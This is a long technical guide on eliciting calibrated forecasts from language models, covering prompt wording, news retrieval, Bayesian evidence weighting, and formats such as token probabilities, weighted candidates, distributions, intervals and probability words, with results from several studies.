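The basic prompt did well in large part because it produced low probabilities. Judging by the published scores, only about a quarter of the events happened. The basic prompt scored 0.341 on those events and 0.050 on the events that didn't happen (lower is better). When the researchers had PaLM 2 give a rationale first, its probabilities rose, which worsens the overall score when most answers are No.

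They therefore also averaged the scores with equal weight for events that happened and events that didn't. The market then came first at 0.175, the personas scored 0.186, and the news version (0.1950) barely beat the basic prompt (0.1955). This measure is also biased. If a quarter of events happen, the best single forecast for all of them is 25% under the ordinary Brier score but 50% under equal weighting. The personas may have done well just because their forecasts were higher. Neither score shows which prompt made better use of the information in PaLM 2.

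### Searching for a prompt automatically

At Metaculus, Wilson automated the search for a better prompt around the middle of 2025. The program started from the company's standard prompt and had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose 25 alternatives. It tested them on 112 questions, then had Gemini alter and combine the five best into another 25, and repeated this step until it had tested 100 prompts. Wilson ran the search separately for three models and checked the best prompts on 230 other questions. All the prompts included recent news.

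The questions were still open, so Wilson scored forecasts against the Metaculus community's forecast. If the community's probability is *c* and the model's is *p*, the score is

100 × [*c*(log₂ *p* + 1) + (1 − *c*)(log₂(1 − *p*) + 1)]

Higher scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0. The highest possible score on the 230 questions was 38.8, from copying the community's forecasts exactly.

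| Model | Standard prompt | Top prompt from the search | Second prompt from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The only statistically significant improvement was to 11.7, for GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model. Its best prompt on the first set of questions did much worse than the runner-up on the second set, so 112 questions with one run each were too few to rank the leading prompts reliably. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the search found no prompt better than the one it started with.

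The prompts found for GPT-4.1 also raised the scores of GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, both also from OpenAI, but lowered those of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wilson treats this pattern as tentative, but retesting a prompt after switching models is still worthwhile. Harmful prompts were easier to find than helpful ones, and they scored badly again on the second set. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their name seemed to do worse than the standard prompt here as well, though Wilson only looked at this briefly.

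Scoring against the community's forecast doesn't require waiting for outcomes, and the scores are less noisy because the target is a considered probability instead of a single Yes or No. It works well for finding prompts that make a weak model's forecasts more sensible, but it can't show that a model has become better than the community. If the community's forecast is 60% and the model's is 80%, the model scores −12.2, while copying the community would score 2.9. If the true probability is 80%, the model's forecast is better, and scoring against outcomes would on average give it 27.8, compared with 14.6 for the community's forecast. A prompt search that scores against the community will reject any prompt that leads a model to disagree with it, even when the model is right.

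### Supplying news

A model has no information about events after its training cutoff unless the prompt supplies it. Halawi and colleagues used a model to write search queries for articles, some based on subquestions. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and the economy as well as polls. A cheaper model then rated the articles for relevance and summarised the useful ones. The forecasting model did best when given 15 summaries in order of relevance.

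Adding news to a prompt doesn't always improve forecasts. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without ten news snippets. With news, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.0% for GPT-5, but fell from 66.0% to 62.7% for GPT-4.1, from 62.7% to 58.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 63.3% to 61.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each change amounts to three to six questions, so chance could explain it. Some changes within single topics were larger, such as DeepSeek-R1's fall from 68% to 40% on entertainment, but each topic had only 25 questions.

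The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One question was whether applications for "MATS" would open in March. Without news articles, the model treated MATS as an academic programme and gave a probability of 58%. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the forecast fell to 35%. Applications did open in March. The question never spelled out the name, so the search engine had no basis for returning articles about the right MATS.

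Another question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. News of rapid increases raised the forecast from 12% to 42%, and the correct answer was No. Karkar and Chopra say the model switched its answer to Yes, but its full output still answers No. A third question asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. News that the index was close to 6,000 raised the forecast from 34% to 54%, and the index then stayed below 6,050. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, meaning too much weight on the latest news. But the model didn't have the index's current level when it made the first forecast, and one wrong outcome doesn't show that 54% was unreasonable.

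Tests on past events need particular care with dates. Karkar and Chopra set a date limit on their searches but still had to remove some later articles. Halawi and colleagues point out that choosing forecast dates by counting back from the resolution date also reveals part of the answer, because a question such as "Will this happen by June?" resolves early only if the answer is Yes.

### Weighing each piece of evidence separately

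Most systems put all the evidence into one prompt and ask for a probability. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model instead judges each piece of evidence separately, and ordinary software combines the judgements using Bayes' rule.

For a yes-or-no question, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, divided by how probable it would be if not. Then:

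final odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

This example uses invented numbers to estimate the probability that Starship would lift off before 1 May 2023. If 40% of comparable launches lift off in time, the prior odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. If 90% of rockets that fly in time have a launch licence by this point, compared with 30% of those that miss the deadline, the likelihood ratio for the licence is 0.9/0.3 = 3. If a fault like the frozen valve occurs in 30% of launches that meet the deadline and 50% of those that miss it, its ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The final odds are 0.667 × 3 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or 55%.

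This shows how much each item changes the forecast. The valve fault, for example, lowers it by 12 points, from 67% to 55%. It also shows how counting the same fact twice distorts the forecast. If a second article about the licence counted as new evidence, the odds would triple again to 3.6 and the forecast would rise to 78%.

LEAP works through the following steps:

1. It calculates the prior from historical data if there is a reliable series. Otherwise it asks the model for one without showing it any evidence.
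2. It shows the model one piece of evidence at a time. The model describes in set terms how strongly the item supports or opposes each outcome, and names the original source.
3. It repeats each of these requests and reduces an item's weight if the answers disagree.
4. It keeps only one item from each original source, to avoid double counting.
5. It converts the descriptions into likelihoods with a fixed rule and combines them with the prior.

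The same approach works for questions with several possible answers and for numerical estimates. When those estimates are based on past data, LEAP also discards values more than four standard deviations from the prior average, because these are probably mistakes such as a wrong unit.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt containing the same evidence. With LEAP, the Brier score improved from 0.297 to 0.192 for Grok-4.20-Fast, from 0.274 to 0.210 for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 0.264 to 0.252 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It barely changed for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and got slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.231 to 0.237). LEAP raised the accuracy of all five models by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points, so it did more than make their forecasts less confident. The test set included questions that involved looking up existing facts as well as forecasting questions, and most of the models were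 small and cheap.

A further experiment, on a subset of the questions, separated the parts of the method:

| Method | Tokens per question | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all the evidence | 5,733 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior added | 6,521 | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| The same, with the prior and the mean of two answers | 11,753 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP with one request per item | 5,869 | 0.222 | 0.122 |
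| Full LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The second row compares two ordinary prompts on a 2026 system. Adding a base rate improved the Brier score by 0.018, somewhat more than older models gained in the 38-prompt study when asked to think of a base rate. The size of this gain is uncertain because the published scores have no margins of error. Weighing the items separately improved the score by another 0.029 and used fewer tokens than the prompt with the prior. The prior was essential to LEAP, which scored 0.281 without it, worse than the single prompt.

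Bayesian reasoning therefore made forecasts worse when Schoenegger and colleagues asked models to do it in their answers, and better when LEAP's software did the calculation. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models and questions were different. But LEAP had real evidence, checked it for repetition and multiplied correctly, and the earlier prompt didn't ensure any of this.

### How good the forecasts are now

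The models in the 38-prompt study were well behind today's forecasting systems. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of the best bots with a team of its professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The gap narrowed to 1.25 points in spring 2026, and the teams were statistically tied that summer. The best individual professionals still lead. According to Wilson, professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking of individual people and bots. They held six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.1 points, so choosing good bots also matters.

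These bots are complete systems, many of which search for news and average several forecasts, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of prompt wording. After its tournament in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus surveyed the developers and recommended two practices: averaging several forecasts, and reviewing a bot's reasoning on past questions to improve its prompts and scaffolding (the code around the model that handles tasks such as searching and averaging). Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered 39 developers in fall 2025, found that scaffolding made a much larger difference when everyone was using a leading model.

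Wording probably matters less for the strongest models than it did for weak ones. A change that moved Llama-2-7B's score by 0.09 made no real difference to GPT-4's, and Wilson's search helped GPT-4.1-nano but not DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason at length before answering may already take the steps that a longer prompt would specify. But they still need information about recent events, which they can't get by reasoning.

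### What to include

Here is a fuller version of the earlier Starship request (the base rate is invented):

```
Question: Will SpaceX's Starship lift off before 1 May 2023?
Resolution: Yes if the rocket leaves the pad intact, under its
own power, by 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April 2023.
Otherwise No.
Today's date: 18 April 2023 (12 days left).
Base rate: 8 of 20 comparable launches met a deadline like this.
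Evidence published by today:
- 14 April: SpaceX received a launch licence.
- 17 April: A frozen valve stopped the first attempt. SpaceX
  plans to try again in a few days.
Before answering, describe the outcome if nothing changes, one
way the answer could be No, and one way it could be Yes.
Give the probability that the question resolves Yes, from 0 to 1.
```

The resolution criteria define the event. In this example, they exclude an explosion on the pad and specify the time zone. They should also spell out abbreviations and name the organisation involved, to help the model and any search engine that uses the text. The mix-up with the trucking show would have been unlikely if the question had given the academic programme's full name.

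A model can use the dates in a prompt to work out how much time is left. An event with a 5% chance of happening each week has a 19% chance within four weeks and a 74% chance within 26. Without today's date, the model may answer as if little time had passed since its training cutoff and get the remaining time badly wrong.

Evidence in the prompt should be recent and relevant, with a date on each item and only one entry for each original source. If a prediction market covers the question, its price is strong evidence. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it. Anyone who wants an independent forecast to compare with the market should leave the price out.

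The base rate should come from actual counts where possible, and the prompt should describe the cases counted, because "comparable launches" could mean all rocket launches or only the first flights of new rockets. If there are no data, the requester can ask the model to estimate a base rate before it gives a forecast. The evidence that this helps is weak, but the instruction did no harm in the 38-prompt study.

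The request for reasoning in the example follows Metaculus's standard prompt, which also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. A bot that used this prompt with o1 and a news service won Metaculus's bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and Wilson's search failed to improve the prompt for DeepSeek-R1. There is little reason to add a persona, an offer of a tip or an appeal to the requester's career, because none of these significantly improved forecasts in the 38-prompt study.

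The last line of the prompt should specify which outcome the number refers to. Karkar and Chopra asked for a Yes or No and a "confidence" from 0 to 1, which could mean confidence in the answer or the probability of Yes. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have been worse than 0.34. The scoring probably treated some confident Noes as high probabilities of Yes.

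## Choosing how the probability is expressed

The Starship request ended with an instruction to give one number from 0 to 1. The instruction could instead have been to give a word, several candidate numbers, or a plain Yes or No. For a Yes or No, software would read the probability the model assigned to the answer. The table shows a possible last line of the request for each form, with invented answers.

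| Form | Last line of the request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage | Give the probability of lift-off before 1 May as a percentage. | 70% |
| A word | Describe the chance of lift-off before 1 May as very unlikely, unlikely, even, likely or very likely. | Likely |
| Candidates with weights | Give 5 estimates of the probability of lift-off before 1 May, each with a weight. The weights sum to 1. | 70% (0.40), 60% (0.25), 80% (0.20), 50% (0.10), 30% (0.05) |
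| Distribution over outcomes | List the possible situations on 1 May with a probability for each, including "none of the above". The probabilities sum to 1. | Flown 0.68, still waiting 0.27, destroyed on the pad 0.03, none of the above 0.02 |
| Percentiles of a quantity | How many days after 17 April will Starship lift off? Give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. | 2, 6, 60 |
| Token probability | Will Starship lift off before 1 May? Answer only Yes or No. | "Yes" 0.56, "No" 0.14 |

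In the last row, the remaining 0.30 is the probability that the reply starts with something other than "Yes" or "No". Dividing 0.56 by 0.70, the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", gives a forecast of 0.80.

### Written numbers and token probabilities

Any model can write its probability as a number, but many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. Researchers have disagreed about which of the two is better calibrated. Tian and colleagues (2023) favoured written numbers, while Ni and colleagues (2024) favoured token probabilities for less common questions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the result can depend on the text before the answer when the researcher reads its token probability.

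The researchers gave four sets of short factual questions to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model wrote its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers then kept the guess, the written probability and the correctness verdict fixed, changed only the text before the guess, and measured the guess's token probability again. For a guess of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

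The written probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.702, and this could not change. The token probabilities of the same guesses ranged from much worse to somewhat better:

| Text before the guess | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 |
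| The original request for a guess and a probability | 0.757 |

In the first row, written numbers separate right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities do, but in the last row they do worse. Between those two rows, the AUROC gap between the two measures changed by 0.189 on average, compared with an average gap of 0.145. The gap in calibration error (ECE) changed by 0.287, compared with an average gap of 0.304. Counting only statistically clear changes, the better measure switched in 8 of the 20 combinations on each metric. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same kind of shift.

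Most of the change came with the instruction to give only a short guess. A likely reason is that a chat model often answers a plain question with a full sentence, so "Paris" is an improbable first word even if the model's data leave no doubt about the capital of France. The token probability then reflects style as well as uncertainty. It averaged 0.149 after the plain question and 0.732 after the original request. The values after the plain question were usually below the models' accuracy and those after the original request were always above it, so which are better calibrated depends on how hard the questions are. When a model got fewer than half of its answers right, the values after the original request never had the lower ECE.

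These results could explain why the earlier studies disagree. Some researchers read token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer, some used a prompt with an added request for confidence, and some don't report which prompt they used. Kim and Kang's experiment shows that such differences can reverse the result of a comparison, though it can't show that they did so in any particular study. The earlier studies also differed in other ways. For example, Tian and colleagues compared written numbers with probabilities estimated by sampling.

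Multiple-choice questions give steadier results, probably because the prompt already asks for a single letter. The surrounding text never reversed Kim and Kang's AUROC comparison in that format. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) used multiple-choice questions in seven languages and found that token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by the frequency of each answer over repeated requests, then hedging words, then written numbers. A yes-or-no forecast resembles a multiple-choice question in that the software compares a few fixed tokens, but neither study tested forecasts.

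Anyone who uses token probabilities to decide which answers need a human check should set the threshold with the same prompt they will use in practice. The same answers could nearly all fall below a threshold of 0.6 with one prompt and mostly exceed it with another.

Written probabilities also do a poor job of separating correct answers from plausible wrong ones when someone else supplies the answer. In Kim and Kang's tests, a correct answer received on average only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two received equal confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. On one set of questions, changing the spelling of a correct answer from a less usual form to the standard one raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the gap between correct and wrong answers. The models also gave slightly more confidence to their own wrong answers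 than to other models' wrong answers. Earlier work found that chat models were more confident in an answer of their own than in the same answer from a user.

Token probabilities are even harder to interpret when the model reasons before answering. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked GPT-4.1 mini for several estimates in a fixed layout. In 76% of replies, the model put almost all the probability on one value for the first number in the final layout, apparently because it had already drafted its estimates in prose and was copying them. A token probability read at that point measures how reliably the model copies, so the uncertainty in the forecast has to be estimated another way.

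### Several candidates with weights

When a model gives a single percentage, it is often a round number near 0% or 100%. This makes it harder to study how models respond to new evidence, because a forecast that starts at 100% can't rise. Jhang's main experiment tested whether asking for five weighted estimates reduces this problem.

Each item had a short description of a scene, a statement that might be true of it, and two extra human-written sentences, one that should make the statement more likely and one that should make it less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. The model gave a probability without either extra sentence and, in separate conversations, with each one. Jhang ran 15 configurations (models with particular settings) on 120 or 240 items.

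The single-estimate prompt asked for the probability that the statement was true. The other prompt asked for five estimates with weights that sum to 1, and Jhang took their weighted mean. In the table, "extreme" answers are 5% or less, or 95% or more. "Movement" is the average change in the right direction, in percentage points.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
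|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low effort) | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

Across all 15 configurations, the share of extreme answers fell by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. Movement fell by as much as 13.7 points and rose by at most 0.5. Small models generally lost the most movement.

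The data give only the direction of a correct update, so we can't tell from them whether 20 points was too much for OLMo-2 or 6 points too little. A lower share of extreme answers isn't necessarily an improvement either, since some statements really are almost certain. The movements in the wrong direction are more informative. With one estimate, OLMo-2 moved the wrong way on about 16% of the extra sentences and didn't move on 29%. With five, it nearly always moved, but about 40% of the movements were in the wrong direction, and the share in the right direction rose only from 55% to 59%. For this model, the five-estimate prompt mostly replaced unchanged answers with movements in the wrong direction.

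Five estimates in one reply are also a poor substitute for five separate requests, because the model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. If the five were independent, their average would vary less than half as much between runs as a single estimate. When Jhang repeated some requests, the average gap between two runs of GPT-6.1 Sol was 2.3 points with one estimate and 2.0 with five. The gap fell from 9.6 points to 7.7 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 7.7 to 9.5 for OLMo-2.

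The requester also has to choose how to get one probability from the candidates. The invented Starship answer gives 70% if the software takes the candidate with the highest weight, 65.5% if it takes the weighted mean and 58% if it takes the plain mean. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the extra sentences moved the top candidate most and the plain mean least. For Gemma 4 31B, the top candidate moved 0.6 points more than a single estimate did, the weighted mean 2.9 points less and the plain mean 7.0 points less. Jhang made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation on new items.

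In a small test with 30 items, asking for five estimates reduced the average movement less when the prompt left out the weights. GPT-4o mini's average movement was 21.6 points with one estimate, 13.2 with five weighted estimates and 18.7 with five unweighted ones. GPT-4.1 mini showed the same pattern (20.5, 12.0 and 18.3). The unweighted estimates were also much closer together, with a typical spread of 7 or 8 points instead of 15 to 22, so they gave less information about the alternatives.

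### "You learned" and "someone said"

Jhang also varied how the prompt introduced the extra sentence, using either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With single estimates, the second wording reduced movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations, from the 16 to 29 points seen with the first. The reduction for gpt-oss-120b was 0.9 points, which could be chance, and Qwen3.5-4B showed no reduction.

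Some reduction is reasonable, because an anonymous remark is weaker evidence than an established fact, but it should shrink the movement without reversing it. In the seven configurations for which Jhang compares the two rates, however, wrong-way movements became more common. The rate rose from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2 and from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one item about two college football players, the extra sentence was a claim that all the players were 10 years old. It lowered a Gemma model's probability from 80% to 0% when presented as something learned, but raised it to 100% when presented as something that someone said. The model may have treated an implausible rumour as a reason to believe the opposite, though one item can't establish that.

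Forecasting prompts often include some news summaries that state a fact and others that attribute it to a source. Writing "SpaceX received a launch licence" for one item and "someone said the valve is fixed" for another tells the model to weigh them differently. This is useful if the items really differ in reliability, but otherwise they should all be worded the same way. Jhang tested only an anonymous "someone", so naming a newspaper or an official could have a quite different effect.

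### A distribution over the possible answers

For questions with more than two possible answers, the model can list them all and divide a total probability of 1 among them. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared this with asking for one answer and a confidence, and with asking for two guesses and a probability for each. In all three cases they took the most probable answer and scored the confidence in it, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. These are the Brier scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions (lower is better):

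| Model | One confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.199 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 |

The full distribution also did best on two sets of open questions, where GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.288 to 0.210. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

Part of the improvement came from lower confidence. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain in Brier score, but its AUROC barely moved, from 0.658 to 0.670. The model became much less overconfident, but its probabilities were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760, so for that model the distribution added information about which answers were likely to be right.

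Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the instruction. Without the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, Qwen3-4B's Brier score on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.247 to 0.393. Rescaling these numbers in software (turning 0.7 and 0.4, which sum to 1.1, into 0.64 and 0.36) lowered the score to 0.199, which is better than the original 0.247. GPT-4.1's scores followed the same pattern with smaller differences. On open questions, however, both models had a lower AUROC with rescaling than when they wrote probabilities that summed to 1 (0.674 instead of 0.718 for GPT-4.1).

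Open questions also need a "none of the above" option, because the model can't list every possible answer. Without that option, Qwen3-4B had to divide all the probability among the answers it had listed, and its Brier score worsened from 0.333 to 0.476. GPT-4.1 recalled the right answer more often, and its score worsened only from 0.210 to 0.226.

The method failed on mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored worse with a distribution (0.298) than with a single confidence (0.240). Asking for alternatives also lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, and asking for two guesses had a similar effect. The researchers think this happens because a mathematical solution usually leads to one result, which leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Further training on the task removed most of the loss, but that isn't an option for someone who only writes prompts.

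A yes-or-no forecast has only two outcomes, so a distribution adds little to a single probability. It also can't replace the complement test, in which you ask for the probability of a claim and of its opposite in separate requests and check whether they sum to 1. A model that writes both numbers in one reply will nearly always make them sum to 1.

### Intervals and percentiles for quantities

When the answer is a quantity, such as a price or a number of deaths, the model can give a range. A 90% interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The models could search a collection of earlier news articles. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini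 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest coverage at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company, so models released since may come closer to 90%.

Coverage alone would reward a model for giving enormous ranges. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for width to a penalty for missing. For a 90% interval from *l* to *u* and a true value *y*:

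score = (*u* − *l*) + 20 × (distance from *y* to the interval, or 0 if *y* is inside)

Lower scores are better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the allowed error rate, here 2/0.10 = 20. One question asked for the 2025 deficit in the world's silver supply, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. An interval of 100 to 140 would score 40, its width. An interval of 120 to 130 is a quarter as wide but misses by 2.4, so it would score 10 + 20 × 2.4 = 58. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms, since otherwise questions with answers in the billions would far outweigh those with single-digit answers.

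Their prompt asks for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound in the units of the resolution criteria, and it names the 90% level. When the prompt didn't name the level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and its interval score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Claude Opus 4.6 showed nearly the same drop. Because the interval score also worsened, naming the level did more than widen the ranges.

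Coverage was lowest for large numbers. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000, and several contained fewer than half. Higher reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6% in a test where the prompt supplied background and the model couldn't search. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested 95% intervals for population statistics and also found that they contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates in that study, but more reasoning didn't consistently help.

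In the OpenEstimate study, Renda and colleagues asked models for full probability distributions for averages from three databases, on salaries, company finance and health. They report how many standard deviations it took to include the true values, rather than how often a stated interval contained them. On company finance, even the best models needed about three standard deviations to include 80% of the true values, while a calibrated normal distribution would need 1.3. On salaries, the distributions were too wide if anything, so users can't assume that every range needs widening.

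The central estimates were also only about as accurate as the average of five randomly chosen records from the database. That can still be useful when data are scarce. Combining o4-mini's distribution with five real records gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time in all three databases. With 30 records, that share rose to 82% for company finance but fell to 50% for the health data, where adding the model's distribution no longer helped.

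Renda and colleagues' percentile prompt explains each percentile in words to reduce misunderstandings. A shortened version for a new question:

```
Estimate how much money the average European software
company has raised from investors.
Units: millions of US dollars (3.5 means 3,500,000 dollars).
Give these percentiles for the true average:
5th (only a 5% chance that the true value is below this)
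25th
50th (your best estimate)
75th
95th (only a 5% chance that the true value is above this)
The range should show uncertainty about the average, not the
variation between companies.
```

The last sentence prevents a common confusion between how much the amounts vary across companies and how uncertain the average is. Individual companies may have raised anything from nothing to billions, but the plausible range for the average is far narrower.

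A requester with past questions and known answers can correct the width of intervals afterwards. The method is conformal prediction, which both *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* and *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) use. It works on intervals that the model writes and on intervals built from the percentiles of many repeated answers:

1. For each past question, measure how far the true value lay outside the model's interval. If the value was inside, use the distance to the nearest bound as a negative number.
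2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. With 99 past questions and a 90% target, take the 90th.
3. Move both bounds of every new interval outwards by that amount.

If the 90th distance is 12, an interval of 80 to 150 becomes 68 to 162. For quantities of very different sizes, the calculation should use logarithms, so that it widens every interval by the same ratio. The corrected intervals will contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the originals were, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones. But the method adds the same margin to every interval, so if a model gives equally wide ranges for easy and hard questions, the corrected ranges will be too wide for the easy questions and too narrow for the hard ones. Researchers with access to a model's internal states can also read quantiles from them without asking for a written range.

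### Probability words

People often prefer words to numbers, and a model will readily call an event "likely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers than people did for most of the others. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

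Such a mismatch worsens the expected Brier score because, by the earlier formula, a forecast that is off by *d* adds *d*² to it. If a model means 51% by "possible" and a reader takes it as 37%, the reader's score is worse by 0.14², or about 0.02. That is a larger difference than most prompt changes have made. The coarseness of words matters much less. If a model and its reader agreed on the meanings of five words with evenly spaced probabilities, rounding to the nearest word would add only about 0.003.

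The researchers also tested whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate request what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would give an average difference of 25 points, and four of the 19 models did worse.

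Asking for an explanation along with the number made most models' answers steadier, but it also widened the differences between models and caused some odd failures. In several runs, gpt-oss-20b lost track of the task. In one, it gave "almost certain" 1 out of 100 because it had assessed how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale when explaining "impossible", and answered 90 in one run.

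Readers don't agree on the meaning of these words either. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 560 hedged answers seemed to express. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to the least confident answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones. A forecast can therefore change meaning even when it is translated correctly. This is one reason Terranova and colleagues treat each expression as a distribution instead of a single number.

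### Which form to use

For a yes-or-no event, one percentage is the best default because every model can produce it and software can score it directly. The evidence for weighted candidates and full distributions comes from other kinds of task. To reduce random variation, it is better to send the same request several times than to ask for several estimates in one reply. Weighted candidates are more useful in research on how models respond to evidence, where single answers of 100% would hide the effect. It's still worth checking first, on a few items where the right direction is obvious, that the model's weighted answers move that way.

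A probability distribution suits questions with several distinct outcomes, such as which of six candidates will win an election. The list of outcomes should include "none of the above" unless it is certain to be complete. For problems with a single derivable answer, one answer with one confidence level works better.

When asking for a forecast of a quantity, the request should specify the units and the interval's confidence level. It should also ask for a median along with the bounds, because the midpoint of a lopsided range is a poor best estimate. Once a few dozen questions have resolved, the requester can start correcting the interval widths.

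Token probabilities are most useful to people who run an open model on many short, closed questions and need to sort the answers by confidence. These users should record the full prompt with the scores, because the scores are hard to interpret without it.

When human readers need the probability in words, it's safer to have the model give a number, store that number, and let software choose the word from a fixed table. The range should be printed beside the word, as in "likely (60–80%)".

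## Choosing a rating scale and a rubric

A probability always runs from 0 to 1, but whoever requests a rating has to invent the scale. Some researchers have scored toxic comments from 0 to 1, for example, and others from 1 to 5. To compare scores from different scales, researchers convert them to a common range. A score *r* on a scale from *a* to *b* becomes

*z* = (*r* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

The lowest possible score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. A 1 on a scale from −2 to +2 also becomes 0.75.

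This conversion assumes that the rater uses both scales in the same way, which isn't always true. Suppose a comment is completely harmless. A rater may give it a 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, which converts to 0. On a scale from −2 to +2, the same rater may choose 0, because zero usually means "none". That converts to 0.5, halfway to the maximum toxicity score. Scale sensitivity is the change in a converted score when only the scale changes.

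### Negative numbers and the meaning of zero

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, either included negative numbers or didn't, and allowed either whole numbers only or any value in the range. Five models scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. The researchers compared pairs of scales that differed in only one of these features. They also divided the converted range into thirds (low, middle and high) and counted how many texts changed category.

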